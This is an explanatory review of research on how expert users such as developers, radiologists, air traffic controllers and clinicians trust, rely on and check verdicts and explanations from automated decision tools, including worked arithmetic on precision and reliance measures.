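# Explanations and trust in automated decision tools among expert users

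## What do trust, reliance and explanation mean here?

Automated decision tools examine a case and return a judgement, for example that a piece of code contains a defect, that a scan shows disease, or that two aircraft are heading for a conflict. In skilled work, a specialist usually decides whether to act on the judgement. Psychologists and engineers have studied that decision since the 1980s, at first mostly with automatic controllers and alarms and later with machine learning. The vocabulary comes from this research, and two of its central terms, trust and reliance, seem so similar that people often mistake findings about one for findings about the other.

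A *verdict* is a tool's output on a single case. An *expert user* is someone trained to make the judgement that the tool automates, though studies differ on who qualifies.

Suppose a developer submits a change to a program, and an automated reviewer returns the verdict "reject this change". She can follow the verdict and rewrite the code, check it by rereading the lines in question or running a test, or ignore it and merge the change as it stands. Following a wrong verdict means spending an afternoon repairing sound code, while ignoring a correct one releases a bug to customers. Checking protects her against both mistakes, but it takes time even when it changes nothing.

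### Trust and reliance

Most researchers start from the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of work on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. A developer does not need to trust a coding tool if she can see at a glance that the code is broken, or if she loses nothing when the tool is wrong. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) likewise says that without uncertainty and risk, certainty and control take the place of trust.

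Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs about a tool shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude, whereas some earlier writers had defined it as a willingness to act, or even as the act itself. *Reliance* is the behaviour, meaning whether the person follows, checks or ignores the tool's verdicts. Separating the two is useful in practice because things other than trust also affect behaviour. An operator may leave a system she trusts switched off because she has no time to engage it. Our developer may follow a verdict she thinks is probably wrong because the release is due in an hour and changing two lines is quicker than arguing.

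Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the tool can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the tool's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add that a single overall level of trust can be too coarse. An automated code reviewer might be nearly always right about unused variables and not much better than chance about bugs that depend on timing. A developer whose trust in the whole tool matched its average accuracy would trust it too little on unused variables and too much on timing bugs.

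*Appropriate reliance* requires more than calibration. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), which reviews 22 experiments on the subject, adopts a definition under which people must tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Knowing how often a tool errs does not help a user much unless she can also pick out the errors. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and a user who knows this follows a random 80% of its verdicts. She follows a right verdict in 64% of cases and rejects a wrong one in 4%, so she does the right thing 68% of the time, compared with 80% if she had followed every verdict.

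Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard names for the two ways of getting this wrong. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Those are patterns of use over hours or months, but the same terms fit single verdicts:

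| | The person follows the verdict | The person rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **The verdict is right** | Appropriate reliance | Disuse (under-reliance) |
| **The verdict is wrong** | Misuse (over-reliance) | Appropriate reliance |

The table classifies decisions by their outcomes, which the person does not know when she decides. If a radiologist follows a tool with an excellent record and it makes one of its rare errors, her decision goes in the misuse cell even though she did not reason badly. Checking has no cell of its own because it is a way to find out which row applies.

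### False alarms, misses and precision

A verdict is a *false alarm*, or false positive, if it reports a problem that doesn't exist, and a *miss* if it fails to report one that does. How often the expert encounters each error depends on the tool's error rates and on the *base rate*, which is how common the problem is.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, of which 20 are defective. The tool catches 90% of defects, so it flags 18 of them and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound changes, which makes 49 false alarms. The developers therefore receive 67 warnings, and 18 of these are real. *Precision*, the share of reported problems that are real, is 18 divided by 67, or about 27%. In general, if *d* is the share of cases with a defect, *c* the share of defects that the tool catches and *f* the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags:

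precision = *dc* / (*dc* + (1 − *d*)*f*)

Although both error rates seem low, most of the tool's flags are wrong because sound changes far outnumber defective ones. Finding all 20 defective changes, with the same rate of wrong flags, would raise precision to only 29%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 1% would instead raise it to about 65%. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were defective, the same tool would have a precision of 82%.

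The same tool is right in 949 of its 1,000 verdicts, so a vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95%. But accuracy can mislead when problems are rare, since someone who approved every change unread would be right 980 times. A developer who sees only the tool's warnings would find nearly three in four of them wrong, whereas 931 of the 933 changes it passes are sound. Calibrated trust in this tool would therefore be high when it passes a change and low when it flags one.

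Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and attribute them to this neglect of the base rate. Lowering the amount of evidence needed to trigger an alarm yields fewer misses but more false alarms, and designers often set this threshold without considering how rare the condition is. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applies the argument to cars, where collisions are so infrequent that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming. Ignoring any one of these warnings is therefore usually correct. In the example, ignoring all 67 alarms would be correct 49 times but would let 18 defects through. Checking all of them would take between three and four checks for each defect found.

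### What can accompany a verdict

Whether those checks are worth making and how long they take depend partly on what the developer receives besides the word "reject". Four things are easy to confuse.

An *explanation* is information on why the tool reached a particular verdict. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, built a code reviewer that gives explanations. A language model first recommends accepting or rejecting a change and lists its reasons. A further prompt then makes the model expand on that feedback and mark the relevant lines, so that the developer sees short notes inside the code. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility, which is whether an explanation looks coherent to people, from faithfulness, which is whether it reflects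 the model's actual decision process. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can make users more confident in a verdict than they should be.

*Transparency* is information about the tool as a whole: its design, data, accuracy and limits. An example is a data sheet that lists the programming languages in a reviewer's training data and the reviewer's rate of wrong flags on each. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (Alarcon and Capiola, 2025) describes a similar distinction that computer scientists draw between understanding a model locally, on one instance, and globally. The paper itself uses "transparency" more broadly, to include the information a machine puts out, the user's processing of it and the mental model she forms. This broader use is a helpful reminder that users may not understand the information they are shown.

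*Repeatability* means that the tool gives the same verdict each time it receives the same input. If the developer resubmits a rejected change unaltered the next morning, the tool rejects it again. This rules out one kind of arbitrariness, but the verdict can still be wrong, since a tool can repeat an error indefinitely.

*Checkable evidence* is something delivered with the verdict that lets the user confirm it without trusting the tool. For code, the obvious example is a failing test. Once the developer runs it on her own machine and sees the program crash, it no longer matters how the tool reached its verdict or how often it has been wrong before. In other fields the evidence is rarely so decisive. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues (2026) gave people without expertise in fact-checking an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the underlying evidence. Participants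 used the evidence in every condition. They opened it less often when the verdict came with a prose explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. So people can treat an explanation as a substitute for evidence, although only evidence lets them find out that the verdict is wrong.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it by asking people. The most widely used questionnaire (Jian and colleagues, 2000) has 12 statements, including "The system is dependable", "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". People rate each from 1 to 7, and their trust score is the average after ratings of the unfavourable statements are reversed. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the scale on modern applications and derived a three-item version for experiments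 in which 12 questions would be too disruptive. In the first study, 270 online participants read short descriptions of a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a diagnostic app that had performed well or badly. Trust scores were higher when the described performance was good, and they predicted whether people intended to use the system. This supports the scale as a measure of attitude, but the participants never used the systems, so the study does not show what they would have done.

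Researchers measure reliance by observing people's decisions. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of a person's decisions that match the tool's verdict. But two competent judges will often agree without either relying on the other. In the example above, the developer who approves everything unread agrees with the tool 933 times in 1,000. In most experiments, participants therefore make a decision before seeing the verdict and another afterwards, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. Researchers can then compute the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the tool's answer. For numerical answers, the equivalent is the weight of advice, which measures how far the person moves towards the tool's figure. A doctor who first puts the chance of malignancy at 20%, sees the tool's estimate of 60% and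 settles on 30% has moved a quarter of the way, a weight of 0.25.

Neither agreement nor switching takes account of who was right. For that, *Knowing About Knowing (2023)* uses a pair of measures that look only at disagreements. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person, having started out wrong against a correct tool, switches. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she, having started out right against a mistaken tool, stands firm. Imagine two developers who each judge 100 changes and at first disagree with the tool on 20, where the tool is right in 12 and wrong in 8:

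| Measure | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the tool is right | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Switches when the tool is wrong | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 91% | 91% |
| Switch fraction | 55% | 55% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 42% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 25% |

The two are identical on agreement and switching, but the first ends up right in 15 of the 20 disputed cases and the second in 7. *Adjust for Trust (2025)* reports the same information as two kinds of error, over-reliance (switching to a wrong answer) and under-reliance (refusing to switch to a right one). All of these measures require the correct answer and the person's first opinion. Researchers can obtain both in a laboratory, but in daily work developers seldom write down their own judgement before reading the tool's, so field data tend to show only whether people acted on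 a warning.

### Why the two measures diverge

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both reported trust and reliance, and found that the correlation between them across people was, on average, quite low. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, better reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised use.

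Reliance can also change while stated trust does not. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 online participants judge whether images held more blue or more orange squares, with help from an automated aid. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Over time, participants in one group switched to the aid's answer slightly more often and those in the other slightly less often, though only the difference between the groups was statistically reliable. Stated trust stayed flat in both groups.

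Kohn and colleagues list factors other than trust that drive behaviour. Busy people go along with automation because they lack the attention to do otherwise, and people rely more on themselves when the risk is high. Confidence in one's own skill also matters, and this is presumably where experts differ most from everyone else. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty military aviators on four simultaneous simulated flight tasks, with optional automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The kind of task predicted how much the aviators used the automation, but their scores on Jian's trust questionnaire did not. Aviators under heavier mental workload more often accepted a prompt to switch the automation on. A study of 17 people could easily miss a modest link to trust, but Gao and colleagues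 also found a gap between trust and behaviour among 34 developers, whose trust was highest under one form of feedback and whose agreement was highest under another.

Evidence of this kind from trained people is scarce. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and many of the tasks had little to do with what they knew.

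## Do experts accept automated verdicts less readily than other people?

The belief that experts resist automation is older than the experiments that test it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book reporting that statistical formulas predicted better than human experts, and those experts were sceptical. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, describe how researchers came to accept anecdotes like this as common knowledge decades before anyone tested them. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) states the current version of the belief, which is that experts discount even superior recommendations while novices follow even poor ones.

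### Professionals who discounted advice

Logg and her co-authors ran their own test with 70 national security professionals, mostly US government employees and contractors, and 301 members of the public from an online panel. They classified people as experts by their jobs, not by measured skill. The professionals made forecasts at work more often than the public did, but averaged only 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day). Everyone guessed a man's weight from a photograph and estimated the probabilities of three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. Everyone received the same numerical advice, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

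Members of the public gave the number more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight whichever source it was attributed to, less than the roughly 30% that people typically give to advice. They were therefore resisting advice in general rather than algorithmic advice specifically. Their greater knowledge can't fully justify this, because the analysis pooled all four questions, including two outside their field (the man's weight and Tesla's car deliveries).

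The professionals seem to have forecast less accurately because they resisted the advice. The public did better than the professionals when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and about equally well when it was labelled as coming from people. This result rests on only three events, though. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts by squared error, so that 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. The advice scored 0.08 and 0.42 on two events. On the third it scored 1.55, because it put the chance of sanctions over a cyber attack at 12%, and the sanctions were imposed two days before the end of the year. Anyone whose own estimate was higher scored better on that question by ignoring the advice.

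People's confidence in their own judgement probably explains part of the discount. In another of the experiments, lay participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

If experts rejected automated advice only because they were overconfident, they should accept a machine that agrees with them. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes a test of this with 16 air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including 12 who worked en-route traffic and three who were finishing their training for it. In the first week they resolved conflicts between aircraft by hand. In the fourth week they saw the same conflicts again, rotated and with the exit points renamed so that nobody would recognise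 them. A supposed automated aid now proposed a solution to each conflict, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the proposals came from the controller's own earlier solutions, and half from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently but safely.

Controllers accepted 75.0% of the proposals based on their own solutions and 56.6% of those based on their colleagues'. They rejected 64 of the 256 proposals based on their own work, and told the researchers they had not recognised it as theirs. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's summary of the follow-up project, gives the number of rejections as 61.

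The experiment cannot show that this result reflects prejudice against machines, because no controller saw the same proposals under a colleague's name. Every proposal would also have resolved the conflict, so there were no wrong verdicts to catch and acceptance was largely a matter of preference. Controllers who don't always solve a conflict the same way will also sometimes reject their own solution from a few weeks earlier, whoever suggests it.

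*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) followed up both possibilities with 14 Swedish controllers, who each faced the same conflict four times. Seven always steered the aircraft they were handling behind the other one, and four always steered it in front. But only three controllers always turned the same aircraft to the right. Their general strategy was stable, but the details varied, and a proposal has to specify those details. Some of the "own solutions" at Shannon were also averages of several attempts rather than exact copies, which made a mismatch more likely.

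To test for prejudice against automation, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some proposals came from automation and others from a fellow controller. The controllers accepted 19 of 20, so the label could have had little effect on acceptance. But in questionnaires they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and closer to their own, although the solutions were identical, and some admitted accepting proposals they disagreed with. Inconsistency could plausibly explain some of the rejections at Shannon. Dislike of automation may explain others, but neither experiment gives much evidence of this.

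### Physicians who followed wrong advice

A similar gap between opinion and action appears in a much larger study of physicians. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight X-rays with the help of written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

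Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ reliably. The label had no detectable effect on either group's diagnoses, so the ratings alone would have overstated radiologists' resistance to AI. Radiologists also marked wrong advice down much more sharply than the other physicians did, which means their ratings were more biased against AI but also better at reflecting the quality of the advice.

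The content of the advice mattered far more than its supposed source. On the two misleading cases, 28% of radiologists got both diagnoses right and another 28% got both wrong. Among the other physicians, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. Overall, radiologists got about half of the misleading cases right and the other physicians got 38% right. The advice may not have caused all of these errors, because some cases were hard and nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice.

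Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists with one another in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a purported AI system and asked them to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
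|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced group did better than the others but still misrated more than half of the images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures to practice because the system was simulated. The system was also unusually likely to mislead, since it was right on the first ten cases and then wrong on three in ten.

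Clinicians who assess a case correctly can still follow misleading AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents read breast images alongside misleading risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had put in the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Specialists with more authority than these trainees might act differently.

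### Spotting errors and needing less help

Two differences between experts and novices could produce both kinds of result even if experts don't dislike machines. Experts can notice errors that novices miss, because they can read the scan or the traffic display themselves. They also have less to gain from advice, because they would get more cases right alone.

The second difference has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Suppose that a scan either shows disease or does not, that a tool is right on 90% of scans, and that its errors are unrelated to the reader's. A novice who is right on 70% of scans will disagree with the tool on 34%. The tool is right on 27% and she is right on 7%, so she should usually give way. A specialist who is right on 95% will disagree with it on 14%, and there she is right on 9.5% and the tool on 4.5%. If she gave way every time, her accuracy would fall from 95%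 to 90%. In general, if *p* is the reader's accuracy and *t* the tool's, the share of disagreements in which the tool is right is:

*t*(1 − *p*) / (*t*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *t*))

When the tool and the reader disagree, the tool is right 79% of the time for the novice and 32% for the specialist. The specialist should therefore overrule most of the verdicts she disagrees with, and an observer who counted only her overrulings would call her resistant. She can do better still if a second look shows her which disputed verdicts are right, and her accuracy would rise to 99.5% if she identified all of them. Real readers and tools often get the same difficult cases wrong, which would leave less to gain from a second look.

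Both differences appeared in an experiment with commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulging arteries) on brain scans. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 scans once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Three were residents with at most a year of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists and three were certified neuroradiologists. The software raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

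In 19 of 30 ratings made without the software, the residents were certain that there was no aneurysm at the spots it falsely flagged. With the software, that number fell to 7, while for the neuroradiologists it was 19 both times. The residents also gained far more from correct verdicts. The share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, compared with a rise from 94% to 97% for the neuroradiologists. These figures are rough because each group had only three readers, but the pattern is what one would expect if the neuroradiologists could spot the software's errors and seldom needed its help. They weren't ignoring the software, since they finished each scan about 36 seconds faster with it.

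Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had flagged, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal repercussions.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a study of 20 professionals using general-purpose AI, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) similarly found that experts more often broke tasks into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often delegated the task and pasted in the result. However, ways of working that preserved people's understanding, including these critical habits, tended to leave more of the task unfinished.

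### Discounting without better judgement

All this excuses an expert only if she is better at the judgement in question. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied experts who were not. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people whether written examples of praise for a student were effective. The automated verdicts came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, well behind current models, and the researchers chose the cases so that 80% of its verdicts were right. Unaided, the tutors were correct 69.6% of the time and the lay people 71.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

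The next table compares unaided judgements with those that people made after seeing a bare verdict. The figures for correct verdicts are calculated from the averages that Chen and colleagues report.

| Share of judgements that were correct | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right: unaided | 75% | 78% |
| Tool right: with its verdict | 79% | 87% |
| Tool wrong: unaided | 48% | 46% |
| Tool wrong: with its verdict | 34% | 25% |

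Wrong verdicts harmed the tutors' results less than the lay people's, but the tutors also gained less from right ones. They moved less towards the tool's verdict in both cases, which is what would happen if they discounted advice in general rather than recognising the tool's errors. Because the tool was right four times in five, they did slightly worse overall than the lay people. The tutors' average age was 22, and more experienced teachers might have had better reasons to rely on their own judgement.

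In one study, expert endoscopists accepted correct AI advice less often than non-experts and were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, with and without an AI system. Four counted as experts because of their years of experience with the condition and with treating its early tumours. When an endoscopist's unaided diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, non-experts changed to the correct diagnosis in 70 of 183 cases (38%) and experts in 16 of 57 (28%). When the unaided diagnosis was right and the AI was wrong, non-experts kept theirs in 37 of 52 cases (71%) and experts in 13 of 18 (72%).

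Four people are too few to represent a profession, but the experts' confidence helps explain the result. They were consistently more confident than the non-experts, though without help they had been right in 71% of these cases and the non-experts in 68%. A person who overestimates her own accuracy will apply the specialist's policy from the example above when the novice's would serve her better.

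Experts can come close to appropriate reliance where results clearly show what a person knows. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that skilled quiz players competing alongside an AI system passed up its help on 3.9% of opportunities and were misled by it on 1.7%. They leaned slightly towards their own judgement.

Expertise can help people judge when to rely on a tool, or it can just make them rely on it less, depending on whether it makes them better at the particular judgement the tool automates. Years of practice and professional titles are imperfect guides to whether it does. The neuroradiologists could see that a flagged vessel was normal, but the national security professionals had no comparable way to inspect a forecast, and the tutors' training gave them no measurable advantage.

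## Which reasons lead experts to act on a verdict?

A specialist who can inspect the case herself can check a verdict instead of trusting it. A good reason can speed up that check by showing her where to look and what to look for. But a reason can also reassure her without helping her check, and experts do not always act on the reasons they rate most highly.

### Bare verdicts, reasons and notes on the code

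Gao and colleagues built an automated code reviewer and tested how programmers respond to different amounts of feedback from it. In May 2025 they recruited 34 people online who said they could program and knew Python. Only eight described themselves as professional software engineers, while another eight had other developer jobs and eight were students. On average, participants rated their own Python skills at 3.2 out of 5.

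Each participant accepted or rejected nine real changes to a collection of simple Python algorithms. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reviewed the changes, and participants saw three kinds of feedback, each on three changes. The simplest kind gave only a recommendation. The second added five to ten reasons, about 320 words in all, on matters such as naming, error handling and correctness. The fullest kind also highlighted the relevant code, and participants could hover over a highlight to read how that code had led to the recommendation.

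| Feedback | Trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the recommendation | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% | 148 seconds |
| Reasons tied to lines of code | 3.99 | 77.5% | 166 seconds |

Only two of these differences are statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants trusted the fullest feedback more than the bare recommendation, and they agreed more often when they saw reasons than when they saw none. The fall in agreement from 89% to 77% could be due to chance. A programming error also paired some changes with one kind of feedback more often than with another, so part of the pattern may come from the changes rather than the feedback.

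Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed notes give people more to object to. Every participant who questioned the AI's reasoning in writing had seen the notes on individual lines. One found the arguments plausible but thought they contradicted the recommendation to reject, and accepted the change. Such an objection might have caught a mistake if the recommendation had been wrong, but all nine recommendations matched the project's actual decisions, so anyone who disagreed with the AI also disagreed with the project. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasons improved people's judgement or made them readier to follow any recommendation.

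Participants mentioned the AI in only 3.4% of the reasons they gave for their decisions, while more than half of the reasons concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. The AI's feedback may have drawn their attention to features of the code that they then judged for themselves. But the AI's reasons covered many of the same topics, so some participants may just have repeated those reasons.

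### Comments that developers resolved or left open

Developers at work can ignore a tool's verdict, unlike participants in an experiment, who have to respond to every one. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments that three AI coding tools had left on proposed changes to 341 Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. Developers resolved 72.9% of the comments from Copilot, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from Codex. Copilot's comments made up about 85% of all those resolved, although the abstract gives that share as 72.9%.

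These rates don't rank the tools fairly. Cursor and Codex commented mostly on functional defects, while Copilot commented more often on documentation and structure. Developers acted on about 67% of comments about functional problems and 74% of those about style and structure. It is also unclear which versions of the tools the developers were responding to, because the dates in the paper conflict. Cynthia and colleagues chose projects that were active after December 2024, when the newest tool they considered appeared, but say they analysed only changes created up to December 2023.

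"Resolved" means that someone on the project marked the discussion as resolved. A developer may do this after fixing the problem or to clear away a comment she rejects. Developers also sometimes accept a comment without marking the discussion resolved, as happened in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions with developer replies that Cynthia and colleagues read.

The replies also show why developers rejected comments. The next table separates core developers, defined in the study as the most active fifth in each project, from the rest and omits less common replies.

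| Developer's reply | Core developers (284 discussions) | Other developers (186 discussions) |
|---|---|---|
| The code is like this on purpose | 29% | 17% |
| The comment is wrong | 11% | 19% |
| Accepted, but not marked as resolved | 19% | 32% |

Core developers most often objected that the tool had missed the purpose of the code. For example, one tool reported that an alert was slow to disappear, and the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. Such knowledge comes from working on the project, so a skilled programmer from outside would lack it too. Some core developers may have been defending their own mistakes.

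Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included replacement code, which they can apply directly on GitHub, compared with 64.6% of comments without it. Including code was the strongest predictor of action in the study, but this may only show that people act more readily when acting is easy.

Developers were slightly less likely to act on longer comments, especially those about functional defects. The median length was 356 characters for comments they acted on and 405 for the others. Citing a rule, an example or a benefit of the change helped a little, but comments that combined four or more types of explanation did worse than those with two. Comments with no explanation had the highest success rate, at 84%, but most of them concerned things like naming and layout, where the reason is obvious.

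All these features together barely predicted which comments developers acted on. Given one random comment that developers acted on and one that they did not, the statistical model ranked the first higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether a comment was correct and worth the trouble probably mattered much more than how the tool had phrased it.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used a stricter measure in 300 open-source projects. They counted a code suggestion as adopted only if a developer then changed the line it referred to into something closer to the suggestion and the change survived into the finished code. By this standard, developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 suggestions from AI reviewers. The stricter definition does not explain the whole gap between this result and Cynthia's, because the projects and tools also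 differed.

Even this measure does not show how often developers accepted the verdict itself. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that received a reply but were not adopted. In 24.0% of these cases, the developer had solved the problem in a different way, and so had accepted that something was wrong but rejected the proposed fix.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians also want reasons that take account of the particular case. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units between February and July 2024. Half had more than 20 years of experience, but none had used AI-based decision support. They discussed a prototype that warns staff up to eight hours before a patient's condition is likely to trigger the hospital's early-warning system, and lists the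 three factors that contributed most to the prediction.

Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate or blood pressure. Length of stay was less useful to them, because they already knew that patients who stay longer face more complications. Nine wanted the tool to account for a patient's history and other illnesses. A few wanted it to show a likely cause, and one nurse said an alert should show sepsis first instead of just reporting a temperature or heart rate. Seven asked for short, optional explanations.

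Some interviewees thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did, and that a difficult diagnosis called for more explanation than a decision about beds. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and matter less as clinicians see how well it performs. This is plausible, but the interviewees had never used the tool and could only say what they expected of it.

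Experts can find an explanation sensible even when it differs from the one they would give a colleague. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts rated AI-generated arguments for a diagnosis as moderately good or good. Yet most gave low scores when asked whether they would explain the case to a colleague in a similar way.

Experts can also accept only part of a recommendation. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to make decisions about real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition that doctors treat in widely different ways. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI. But the clinicians often followed part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed the rest, which a simple count of agreements would not show.

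### Explanations that contradict each other

Many medical tools explain a prediction by listing the factors that influenced it most, as Rahman's prototype does. LIME, a popular method for producing these lists, approximates the model with a simpler one and reports each factor's weight in the simpler model. SHAP, another popular method, divides the predicted probability among the factors. The two methods can produce lists with different factors for the same prediction.

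In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six explanation methods to the same models and measured how often the results conflicted. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the identity and rank of fewer than one in ten of the 11 most influential words. Agreement was much higher in some other cases, including between LIME and a version of SHAP on images.

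Rahman and colleagues showed their clinicians two patients for whom two explanation methods disagreed. For one patient, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm was at the top of the first method's list but missing from the second's. For the other, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. Most clinicians did not mind the disagreement as long as the alert was accurate. They would treat the alert as a prompt to examine the patient, which would tell them more than either list. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor.

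The same interviews contain evidence on the other side. A senior doctor said that clinicians often reach the same conclusion from different evidence, but that information out of context could make them less certain. Three of the 14 warned that ambiguous factors might cause confusion. The clinicians discussed only correct alerts. If an alert might be false, two incompatible explanations could be a useful warning, or could waste time when a patient needs urgent care.

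*Why do explanations fail?* (2024), a review, cites several studies in which conflicting explanations confused people, lowered their trust and led some to reject the system. People's tolerance for such conflicts may depend on what they need the explanation for. A data scientist who wants to know how a model works has no obvious way to choose between two incompatible accounts of it, whereas a nurse who wants to know how a patient is doing can check on the patient. The review also points out that someone defending a decision could choose whichever explanation suits them.

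Twelve of the clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed linked trust to how well the tool's output matched their own thinking. An explanation trusted for this reason may have the most influence on clinicians who already agree with the tool and the least on those who need correcting. However, four said that a plausible explanation could reinforce or challenge their view, and one of them, a senior doctor, said it would prompt a rethink.

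### Questioning a verdict that comes without reasons

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) found that experts can use a tool that gives no reasons, but only in some circumstances, as we would expect if the patient or the image matters more than the explanation. The researchers observed 40 radiologists, all licensed doctors or senior fellows, in three departments of a US teaching hospital for ten months from January 2019.

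The departments used neural networks of that period for lung scans, mammograms and X-rays that show the age of a child's bones. None of these tools explained its results. Radiologists made their own judgement first and then looked at the tool's, which differed from theirs in most of the cases the researchers observed.

Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their conclusions in response to the tool. When it circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, adjusted the contrast and compared earlier scans. They also scrolled through neighbouring slices to distinguish nodules, which stop abruptly, from blood vessels, which continue from one slice to the next. One radiologist who found three unexpected circles dismissed one and added the other two to his findings.

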